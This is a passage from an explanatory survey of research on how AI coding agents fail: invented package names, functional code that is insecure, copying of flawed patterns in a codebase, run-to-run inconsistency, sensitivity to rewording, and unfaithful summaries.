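It is hard to say how common this is. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector for small models that run on a programmer's own computer, and 90 of the 179 names it flagged were already on PyPI. However, at least 54 of those 90 were names such as `pil` and `skimage`, which are the correct import names of well-known packages, apart from capitalisation. Many may have come from correct code, and would cause trouble only if someone copied the import name into an install command.

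### Reducing the rate

Spracklen and colleagues also tried to stop models from producing false names. A DeepSeek model initially produced them at a rate of 16.1%. Adding the names of relevant real packages to the prompt, a form of retrieval, lowered the rate to 12.2%, and asking the model to check its own suggestions lowered it to 13.0%. Self-checking works because three of the four models they tested could tell real names from false ones more than 75% of the time. A model can therefore generate a name that it would reject if asked about it directly.

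Extra training on answers that contained only real packages lowered the rate much further, to 2.7%. But it also made the model much worse at programming, and its HumanEval score fell from 51.4% to 25.3%.

Retrieval did better in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, where it cut the average for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%. *PackMonitor* (2026) instead monitors package names while the model generates them. A method like this can rule out names that aren't on an approved list, but someone still has to keep harmful packages off the list, and the model can still pick the wrong package. For agents, Bagmar and Saraf found that a fixed check of each package's name, source and version before installation closed most of the gap.

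### Models that nobody has measured

Most research on false package names has covered Python and JavaScript, although *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) extends it to Rust. Churilov's study predates Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Churilov also ran the two Claude models without extended thinking and GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning, and did not test agents that can search a registry before they answer. Newer models, more reasoning or registry searches could each lower the rate of false names, but there are no comparable figures to show by how much. Bagmar and Saraf tested some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but only on wrong names they had supplied.

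## Why is code that works often insecure?

Code can use only real packages and pass every test but still let an attacker into the system that runs it. Suppose a company asks a coding agent for a document importer. Customers upload ZIP archives, and the importer unpacks them into a folder named `imports`. An archive stores a name for each file. The simplest code adds that name to the folder's path and writes the file there, so `report.txt` ends up at `imports/report.txt`. The code passes its tests, which upload a few ordinary archives and check that every file is in the right place.

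But the person who makes an archive also chooses the names of the files in it. In a file path, `..` means the folder above, so a file named `../settings.py` lands outside `imports` and could overwrite the importer's own settings. If the server later runs a file that an attacker has replaced, the attacker can take control of it. A line or two of code can prevent this by working out each file's full path first and rejecting any file that would land outside the folder.

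The safe importer and the unsafe one do the same thing with ordinary archives, so tests that use only ordinary archives give the same results for both. To catch the flaw, a tester has to think of the attack and build an archive to attempt it. A customer who tries the importer won't notice anything wrong either.

### Classifying and counting flaws

Security researchers classify flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of the kinds of mistake that make software vulnerable. The American non-profit MITRE maintains it and publishes a yearly list of the 25 most dangerous kinds. The importer's flaw is CWE-22, path traversal. In CWE-89, SQL injection, text that a user types into a form becomes part of a database command. The catalogue is a tree in which broad categories contain more specific ones, so one flaw can belong to several. For example, a program that lets a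 user enter the number of items on a shopping list, and reserves memory for any number entered, has both improper input validation (CWE-20) and excessive memory allocation (CWE-789). A flaw in a particular product gets its own CVE number.

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) were the first to systematically measure these weaknesses in generated code, using GitHub Copilot. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, each designed so that a careless completion could introduce one particular weakness. Copilot produced 1,689 completions, about 40% of which were vulnerable. One task asked for Python code to unpack an archive safely, and all seven usable completions had the importer's flaw.

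The 40% applies to situations that the researchers chose because they were risky, and they did not check whether the code worked. They explained the result by saying that Copilot produces the most likely continuation of the code before it, which may not be the safest. One pair of tasks supports this. Copilot had to write code to check whether a web user was a moderator, and 11 of its 22 completions contained a password or similar secret. When the file already loaded its database password from outside the code, as good practice recommends, only one of 22 completions did.

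### LSCBench

Current agents write far better code than Copilot did in 2021. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether that code is also secure. Its benchmark, LSCBench, starts from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Of these, 115 were publicly reported, and security experts reconstructed the other 35 from flaws in their own companies' Java code. The researchers removed the code that contained each flaw and asked agents to write it again. Each vulnerability became three tasks: filling in a missing function, writing a missing file, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The specifications for the 450 tasks describe what the code must do but never mention security.

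Two held-out test suites grade the result. The functional suite checks the required behaviour, and the security suite tests whether a real attack on the finished program succeeds. Wu and colleagues kept a task only if the original vulnerable code passed the functional suite and failed the security suite, and the repaired code passed both. They also pasted the text of the repair into the vulnerable code as comments, which have no effect when a program runs, and dropped the task if this version passed the security suite.

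Six agents attempted every task once, without internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex and the others in Claude Code.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Share of working code that is secure | Secure in all three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 7.3% |
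| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 2.0% |

Even with Claude Fable 5, nearly three-quarters of the code that passed its functional tests contained a known vulnerability. For 252 of the 450 tasks, none of the six agents wrote code that was both functional and secure. The last column shows that avoiding a flaw once is weak evidence that the agent will avoid it again. Claude Fable 5 avoided only 18 of the 150 vulnerabilities in all three versions of the task.

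These rates don't apply to agent-written code in general. Every task comes from a place in the code where a developer had already made a mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured large projects and complicated repairs when they chose the public vulnerabilities. Most ordinary code offers fewer chances to go wrong. But the security tests check for only one known vulnerability per task, so code that passed may contain others.

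### What agents avoid and what they miss

Agents did best on memory safety, where 34.3% of attempts were both functional and secure. One task came from libheif, a library for reading image files. The missing code had to follow a list of references from one image to another, and the original program crashed when the list was empty. Five of the six agents wrote a loop that handled an empty list, but GPT-5.6 Sol took the first item without checking that there was one.

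In another task, agents had to write a service that attaches storage to a server by running the system's `mount` command with settings from a database. Four agents passed the settings to the command as separate items. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 joined them into one line of text for the system's command interpreter, so an attacker could run a second command by adding it to a setting after a semicolon. Both versions passed the same functional tests.

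Agents made 144 attempts at tasks that risked information exposure, where a program reveals data it should withhold, and only one attempt was both functional and secure. They succeeded in three of 126 attempts at tasks that risked server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch something for them. One of these tasks came from LocalAI, a program for running AI models, which can load a list of models from an address that the user supplies. An address beginning with `file://` points to a file on the server. All six agents wrote code that would open any such file, including the server's list of user accounts. The official fix allows only files inside the models folder.

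Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to where each defence comes from. Checking for an empty list is part of writing a good loop, so a capable model does it without being told. A rule about which files a stranger may read appears in neither the code nor the specification, so the agent has to infer it by imagining how people will use and attack the program. Some of these rules may be impossible to infer, and the agents had nobody to ask. But that is a weak excuse in the LocalAI case, because few programmers need to be told that strangers shouldn't read arbitrary files on a server.

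Taking more turns did not help models much in writing secure code. Claude Fable 5 used the fewest turns per task and secured the most tasks, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 used about twice as many turns and secured fewer tasks. Because these models differ in many other ways, comparing solutions from the same model is more informative. A model's secure solutions generally took about as many turns as its vulnerable ones, except that Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 used more turns for their secure solutions to the largest tasks.

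In one trajectory, Kimi-K3 spent extra turns testing its code but missed a vulnerability. The task was to import settings from an archive of files in YAML, a common text format. Kimi-K3 wrote the importer, and its tests revealed that a corrupt archive produced a false report of success. It fixed this bug and ended with 33 passing checks. But the importer used the YAML library's default reader, which creates any Java object that a file names, so a malicious file could write to the server's disk. None of the 33 checks used a malicious file. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the library's restricted reader and passed both suites.

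### Does the result depend on the benchmark?

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports LSCBench's main finding with a benchmark called SusVibes. Each of its 186 tasks is to implement a feature in a real Python project, where a human programmer's first version of the feature contained a vulnerability. Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-agent scaffold produced working code most often, for 57.0% of tasks, but its code was both working and secure for only 11.8%.

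One failure involved the password check in Django, which should take about the same time whether or not an account exists. Claude's version always gave the right answer, but it returned immediately for accounts without a usable password, so an attacker could measure the delay and learn which usernames are real.

These models date from 2025, and the newer ones did not clearly write more secure code. In SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro wrote working code for 37.1% of tasks, compared with 18.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on tasks that all four tested models solved, 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's code was secure, compared with 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, averaged across three scaffolds.

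SusVibes and LSCBench both select tasks where programmers had made security mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence about other code. In *DUALGAUGE*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead rewrote prompts from three earlier benchmarks into 307 plain descriptions, with no existing code to build on. No model answering in a single pass wrote code that was both correct and secure for more than 15% of the tasks in any of three languages. The Codex agent with GPT-5.4 reached 24.3% in Python, but OpenHands, another scaffold, reached only 9.5% with the same model.

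The low DualGauge scores partly reflect the benchmark's design. In 14 of the 15 functional failures that Patir and colleagues examined, the program's output or interface did not have the form the tests expected, which the short descriptions had left unclear. The security failures are more informative. In nine of the ten failures to control dangerous input, the program had a defence, such as a length limit or a list of forbidden words, but it didn't stop the attack. For example, a version of the document importer might reject names that begin with `/` but still accept `../settings.py`.

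Results are very different on short tasks. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 on CWEval, a set of 119 small programming tasks that tests whether code works and whether it is secure. When the instructions did not mention security, 84.7% of its answers worked and 81.2% were also secure.

| Benchmark | Model and scaffold | Works | Works and is secure | Share of working code that is secure |
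|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | Claude Sonnet 5.5, no scaffold | 84.7% | 81.2% | 96% |
| DualGauge (Python) | GPT-5.4 in Codex | 46.7% | 24.3% | 52% |
| LSCBench | Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 91.1% | 25.1% | 28% |
| SusVibes | Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |

Differences between the models can't account for a range from 21% to 96%. A CWEval answer averages about ten lines and usually contains one risky operation, while the code that LSCBench removes averages 155 lines in the smallest tasks and 4,120 in the largest. CWEval has also been public since early 2025, so Claude Sonnet 5.5 may have seen its tasks in training. No single figure describes how often AI-written code is insecure, but the results from all but the easiest benchmark support the conclusion that passing functional tests is poor evidence of security.

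### Asking for security

LSCBench deliberately leaves out any request for secure code, and it is fair to object that a developer who wants secure code should ask for it. Wu and colleagues tested this objection by rerunning four of the agents with one added sentence asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of functional and secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max reached about 38%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one percentage point. The agents produced working code about as often as before.

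That is a large gain for one sentence, and developers have good reason to include it. But most of the tasks still failed, and success rates for information exposure and request forgery stayed close to zero. More specific requests don't necessarily solve the problem either. The prompts for the main SusVibes results already included a general security reminder. When Zhao and colleagues also told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness to avoid, its rate of secure working code rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%.

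Security advice can also break working code. In one CWEval task, a program puts user-supplied text in a web response header. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a smaller open model, first wrote a version that let an attacker insert extra header lines. When given descriptions of possible weaknesses, it wrote a version that blocked the attack but also rejected ordinary lists of a user's preferred languages. Across all the tasks, this kind of advice lowered its rate of working code from 76.5% to 65.4%. The same advice improved both the functional and the security results of Claude Sonnet 5.5.

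The objection also depends on the user knowing that security is at stake. A professional who asks for a file importer may think of malicious archives, but many people who now use coding agents have never heard of them. These users can add a general reminder about security, but not the specific rules that agents most often miss, such as which files the program should refuse to open.

### Insecure code nearby

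In LSCBench, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that was both working and secure for 20.0% of the missing functions and 30.7% of the largest tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a small gap encourages the agent to reproduce the original code, including its flaw, while a larger task lets it choose its own design. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested the influence of existing code directly by giving agents identical tasks and changing only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project.

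In the more realistic of their two experiments, five agents filled in missing code in real C and C++ projects. Each of the 20 tasks had a secure and an insecure version of the project. One task came from OpenSC, a program for smart cards, where another file contained a function much like the missing one. In the secure version, that function checked that it stayed within its reserved memory. GPT-5.6 Sol read the function in both versions and included the check in its own code only when the function had one.

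On average, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower in the insecure projects. GPT-5.6 Sol fell furthest, from 91.0% to 42.0%.

In the other experiment, three agents had to write a new web application in a folder that already held unrelated applications, which they didn't need for the task. The effects were much smaller. Compared with an empty folder, insecure applications lowered the rate of correct and secure code by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Existing applications whose flaws could not occur in the new one made little consistent difference. This suggests that agents copy particular patterns rather than becoming careless in general when they are exposed to bad code.

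In the C and C++ projects, Sun and colleagues tried warning the agents not to bring in bugs from existing code and, separately, giving them a general security reminder. These warnings reduced the effect, but gaps of 11 to 32 percentage points remained between secure and insecure projects. With the general reminder, all of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions were secure in the secure projects, compared with 68.0% in the insecure ones. An instruction to follow the project's style, which is common in real work, widened the gaps to between 39 and 55 points.

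In the web experiment, the warning against copying bugs also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code, compared with the instruction to follow its style. The agents seem to have relied less on all the existing code, whether secure or not. Sun and colleagues worry that each copied flaw could become an example for the next, making a project steadily less secure. Their experiments cover only a single step, so this remains a prediction.

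### Recognising a flaw and avoiding it

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the agents could detect the flaws they had copied, by asking three models to review vulnerable code they had just written for bugs. In 69.9% of the reviews, the model identified the specific vulnerability that the task was designed to test (64.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 69.7% for GLM-5.3 and 75.8% for GPT-6 Astra). Models rarely mentioned the problem without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in the closing message of 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three models never did.

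So for most of these flaws, the model had the knowledge it needed but didn't apply it while writing. In a separate copy of each conversation, the researchers asked the model why it had written the code that way. In 76.5% of the answers, the reason given was that it had followed existing code with a similar flaw. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the experiment supports this one, since changing the existing code was enough to change the result.

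A model may write a bug that it could find in review. When it fills in missing code, it is likely to match the rest of the project, whereas a question about bugs makes it more likely to describe one. Similarly, in package hallucination, models can often reject a false name that they themselves produced. Wu and colleagues point to training as a possible cause, because developers reward agents for passing tests and most tests do not cover attacks.

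The 69.9% figure calls for some caution. Sun and colleagues asked the models to review only vulnerable code, so it is unknown how often the models would have reported the same bug in sound code. All the flaws were also memory errors, the kind that agents handled best in LSCBench, and recognition could be much lower for a missing rule about who may read what. A one-sentence reminder nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate, so the model could already write much of that secure code, but the reminder hardly helped with information exposure. The models may lack the knowledge to prevent that weakness, as well as failing to apply what they know.

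### Comparison with human programmers

People write insecure code too, and the benchmarks can't show whether agents are worse. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that security benchmarks typically have no matching set of human-written code. Every SusVibes task comes from a feature that a human programmer first wrote insecurely, so the original programmers would have scored zero. Agents that avoid some of the same mistakes look better than those programmers only because the researchers chose tasks that people had failed.

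*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared large samples of code written by people with code from ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The models' code was simpler and more repetitive but had more high-risk vulnerabilities, while the human code had more problems that would make it hard to maintain. All three models are now old. Early experiments with programmers who used AI assistants don't settle the matter, because two of the best known reached partly conflicting conclusions (*Not All Agents Are Equal*, 2026).

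A more recent analysis, cited in *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), covered 7,703 files attributed to AI tools, all from public projects. At least 12.1% of the Python files had a detectable weakness. That is far below the failure rates on LSCBench and SusVibes, as one would expect when most files do nothing risky, but it comes without a comparable figure for human-written code.

*SWE-chat* (2026) compares vulnerability rates in code written with and without agents, using records of developers working with coding agents. Changes that developers left almost entirely to an agent introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of changes people wrote alone, and 3.2 times the rate of changes people and agents wrote together. The counts come from Semgrep, a scanner that looks for suspicious patterns in code, so they include some false alarms and miss flaws that depend on how the program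 is used. The work was also not assigned at random. Developers may give agents different kinds of tasks from the ones they keep, and those who leave everything to an agent may be the least likely to check for security problems.

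## Does the same request get the same answer?

In LSCBench, Claude Fable 5 often avoided a vulnerability in one version of a task and introduced it in another. Those versions asked for different amounts of code, so the different results aren't surprising. But results can also differ when the task is identical.

A programmer who sends a model the same request twice may get a working function the first time and a broken one the second. The result may also change if the programmer rewords the request without changing its meaning, or if a colleague renames a variable elsewhere in the project. Researchers have to measure how much results vary between identical requests before they can tell whether these changes have an effect, because a model that fails a reworded task might also have failed on a second try at the original wording.

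### Why identical requests give different results

The most obvious cause of differing answers is random sampling. Setting the temperature to zero removes that randomness, but the output still varies on real servers, partly because of rounding.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. A token's score can therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one comes first. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) also lists parallel processing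 and hardware-specific optimisations among the causes of varying answers.

Answers can also differ because companies can change a hosted model without changing its name, so a team may be using a different model today from the one it tested last month. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed the version of every scaffold they tested and the name of every model, but they could not fix which build of the model the host ran or how the host routed their requests.

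One changed token may make no practical difference in a short answer, but in an agent's run it can change the next command, and so what the agent reads and does after that. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs in which Qwen3-32B, at a temperature of zero, tried to make Django's `Paginator` class easier to loop over. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with a plan to search for the class and the other with a plan to check the Django source code. In the first run, the model guessed which file to search, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. In the second, it searched a whole directory, read more of the code and completed the task.

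Runs of the same request usually diverge very early. For DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding agents, the first difference typically came at the fifth token when the model ran at its usual temperature. Setting the temperature to zero only delayed it to the 56th.

### How much the results vary

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each combination of three open models, two scaffolds and two temperatures ten times on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 trajectories. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A temperature of zero did not make the scores more consistent, and in one scaffold it cut DeepSWE-preview's average from 31.4% to 20.4%.

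Results on individual tasks vary much more than overall scores, because a task that changes from pass to fail can cancel out one that changes the other way. *AgentLens* (2026) tested GLM-5.1 five times on 32 scenarios. The overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, but 16 of the 32 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. When *WatchPoint* (2026) repeated a run at a temperature of zero, about 12% of tasks changed between pass and fail. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) found that between 12% and 20% of tasks changed for its three models on SWE-bench Pro.

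Some studies have found little variation, but they mostly measured totals. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), Codex and Claude Code had fairly stable overall results across five runs. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) found standard deviations of at most 0.6 points, but its short exam questions leave little room for early differences to grow. Newer models may also be steadier. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of web applications, Claude Fable 5's grade varied about a sixth as much as those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, though each model had only three runs.

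A team choosing a coding agent usually cares more about its own work than about a benchmark average. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka therefore repeated a single task hundreds of times. They gave agents a working program that predicts late flights and asked them to improve it. They scored each improved program by the chance that it would rank a late flight above a punctual one. In the main experiment, they paired three scaffolds with two models and ran each pair 52 times.

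The pairs' average scores ranged from 0.736 to 0.746, while scores from repeated runs of the same pair typically had a standard deviation of 0.011. If a team had run two scaffolds three times each with the same model and compared the averages, it would have picked the worse one 28% to 44% of the time. In another experiment, a larger model clearly did better on average, but if each model had been run only once, the smaller one would still have scored higher 28% of the time.

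Small improvements on a leaderboard need similar caution. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a researcher needs about nine full runs of each agent to reliably detect a gain of two percentage points, and about 36 for a gain of one point. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five attempts per task.

### Measuring consistency with pass^k

Pass@k gives credit if any of k attempts succeeds, so it can make an inconsistent model look good. Its counterpart, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. If c of n attempts pass, the estimate is

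pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all passed.

Suppose again that a model passes three of ten attempts. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts out of ten, and only one contains nothing but passes, so pass^3 is 1/120, or about 0.8%. Pass@3 for the same ten attempts is about 71%. Cubing the 30% success rate overestimates pass^3 on average, and here it would give 2.7%.

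Even when an agent usually succeeds, its chance of succeeding every time falls quickly with repetition. An agent with a 90% chance of completing a nightly job has only a 59% chance of completing it on all five nights of a working week (0.9⁵), assuming the nights are independent.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated both measures for their agents. The last column below shows what pass^5 would be if the agent had the same chance of success on every task.

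| Model and scaffold | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | pass^5 if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 10% |

Both agents are far more consistent than you would expect from the last column, because they solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never. Devstral-2's average of 63.5% is therefore a poor guide to how reliably it would do any particular task. Finding that out requires running the task several times.

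### Rewording the request

An early benchmark, ReCode, altered the descriptions, names, syntax and formatting in short programming problems. Models of the time were most sensitive to changes in syntax, according to the summary in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026). *Code Roulette* (2025) later found that typos, synonyms and paraphrases all changed the code that models wrote. But it measured how much the code's structure changed, and two programs with very different structures can both be correct.

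The best recent evidence on coding agents comes from *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026), which compared the bug reports in SWE-bench with 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents. The developers' requests were mostly casual, and 88% stated only the problem, sometimes with a detail such as a link or a date, compared with 7% of the benchmark's descriptions. Kim and colleagues then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests and gave both versions to seven models.

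The rewritten requests lowered success rates by 6.4 percentage points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate fell from 53.9% to 45.9%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 42.1% to 36.7%. The rewritten requests differed in both style and content, so Kim and colleagues tested the two separately. Changing only the style had small effects that varied from model to model. For bug reports, stating what the program should do instead raised the success rate by about eight points. For new features, explaining why the user wanted them raised it by up to seven points. Steps to reproduce a bug and details of the user's computer made no measurable difference.

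Most of the fall therefore came from missing information. "This crashes on empty input, fix it" is a different request from one that also specifies whether the program should return zero or show an error message. Without that detail, a model may reasonably choose the wrong behaviour. Users can therefore ignore their tone and focus on describing the result they want. The study did not include the strongest models, though, and a language model wrote the casual versions.

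*Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) examines how small a change in wording is enough to make a model fail. The method generates many variants of a task description and tests them in order of distance from the original, starting with the nearest, until the model fails. The distance to that failure, averaged over many tasks, measures how robust the model is. Models were less robust on complex tasks and on advanced topics such as multi-threading, where parts of a program run at the same time.

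The method is new, but the four models tested are old (Gemini-pro, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon 7B), so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The published algorithm also runs the model only once on each variant. If the model's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same, a chance failure could end the search early and make the wording seem to matter more than it does.

### Changing the surrounding code

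Sun and colleagues showed that agents write less secure code when similar code in the project is insecure. A stricter test of consistency changes how the existing code looks but not what it does. For *A Jagged Frontier* (2026), Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues built a tool that makes 14 kinds of harmless change. Some are edits that a programmer might make, such as renaming a local variable or swapping the two branches of an `if` statement and reversing its condition. Others are deliberately odd, such as adding code that never runs. The researchers applied each kind of change throughout three large projects, and the projects' tests all gave the same results as before. Checking that results stay the same after a change that shouldn't affect them is a form of metamorphic testing.

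They then chose 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Each agent attempted each task 20 times in the original project and once in each of 20 altered versions. This let the researchers separate the effect of the changes from ordinary variation between runs. Four models, two scaffolds and two benchmarks gave 16 combinations.

The changes lowered the success rate in 13 of the 16 combinations, but the drop was statistically significant in only six. The average drop was about two percentage points. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in the mini-SWE agent scaffold on SWE-bench Pro, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it. No model was consistently the most robust. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6 lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE agent but 5.5 in OpenCode.

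Harmless changes also raised the cost of successful runs. On SWE-bench Verified, the cost rose in all eight combinations, by between 4.0% and 22.9%. The trajectories suggest why. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a word from the bug report and found several lines that did nothing, which the researchers had planted. In another, Kimi K2.5 attributed a test failure to a line of text that the researchers had split in two, ruled out its own changes as the cause, and submitted a patch that didn't work.

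These effects are small for ordinary bug fixing, and the planted lines were more confusing than most real code. But Mahmud and colleagues chose the changes at random, and someone who searched for the most harmful ones could do more damage. Effects can also be larger on other tasks. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), changes that preserved the code's behaviour cut the success of agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, by about a third on average.

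### Consistency on easy questions

A model might be inconsistent on a hard task only because the task is near the limit of its ability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are also inconsistent on questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants.

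The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same models averaged 85.8%. The best reached 92.4%, and *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra. All five models could answer every question in every family at least some of the time, so their lower scores didn't come from a lack of ability.

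Part of the drop is arithmetic, since four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right will all be right only 89% of the time. The questions were also not a random sample, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The results are more informative about images than about code, since 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text questions. The exam still shows that a score of 97% on one try can hide failures that users will meet regularly.

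### Can several versions check each other?

If one program is unreliable, a developer could generate several and use the answer that most of them give. Engineers proposed this in the 1970s for programs written by separate teams, and called it N-version programming. It works well only if the versions fail on different inputs, but in 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed that separately written programs often fail on the same ones. That problem and the cost of paying several teams limited the method to a few safety-critical systems. Language models remove most of the cost, but they may still make the same mistakes as each other. Churilov found that five models invented the same 104 package names, which suggests that they do.

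Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested whether programs written by LLMs fail independently. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems from the PROBE benchmark, in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then checked whether the rest failed the same further tests. If failures are independent, a program that fails four of ten tests and another that fails five should share two failures on average (4 × 5 / 10).

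On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than that. The figure rose to 71.8% on edge cases, such as the largest input that the problem allows. Shared failures don't prove that the programs contained the same mistake, because some tests are harder than others. The cause makes little difference for voting, since the majority is wrong either way.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. In one problem, which asked whether values on a grid were connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on totals such as the grid's size instead of looking at where the values were. In another problem, many programs used a slow method and ran out of time on the same large inputs.

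Majority voting raised average reliability only a little, from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five. That was less than half of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. With five programs, mixing models achieved 44% of the possible gain, compared with 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. No combination beat the best single model. The most reliable pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98.

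A developer with access to one clearly better model should therefore use it before paying for a vote. The study did not include the strongest current models, whose failures may overlap less. Among the twelve models tested, the stronger ones had more distinctive failures, although several programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together. Contest problems are also unusually well suited to voting because each has a single correct output. Two agents that fix the same bug may edit different files, which leaves no simple way to count votes.

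Generating several versions works better when a developer can score each one independently. In the flight-delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated the effect of making three attempts and keeping the one that did best on a separate set of flights. The typical improvement over the starting program was about 30% larger than with one attempt. They first rejected any program that broke the rules on which data it could use. The seven highest scores in the main experiment all came from such programs, so a team that kept the highest score without this check could easily have chosen one.

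## How do models fail when the output is text rather than code?

In the flight-delay experiment, a separate set of flights showed which of several programs predicted best. No similar test exists for a paragraph that explains what one of those programs does, and a wrong sentence reads as smoothly as a right one. A person has to check the text against its source, but people usually ask for a summary because they don't want to read the source.

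### Faithfulness

A text is faithful if it says only what its source supports. The source might be a function, a code change, a bug report or a news article. Take this invented Python function:

```python
def load_settings(path):
    if not path.exists():
        return {}
    return json.loads(path.read_text())
```

A model might summarise it as "Loads the settings at startup. If the file is missing, creates it with default values."

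The second sentence contradicts the code, which returns an empty dictionary and creates no file. A developer who believes it could spend an hour looking for a file that never existed. The words "at startup" are a different kind of error. The program may well load its settings then, but this code doesn't show when it does. *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) traces the distinction to a 2020 study of document summaries, which called contradictions intrinsic hallucinations and unsupported additions extrinsic ones. Extrinsic errors take longer to check because the reader has to look beyond the source, and some turn out to be true.

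Requirements are especially prone to unsupported additions. For example, a model might change "the page should load quickly" to "the page should load within two seconds" when nobody on the team chose that limit, and somebody may later write a test to enforce it. If the model only suggests the limit, the team can discuss it first.

A faithful text can also leave out what the reader needs. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on questions about code because it omitted key facts more often.

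### Summaries, commit messages and review comments

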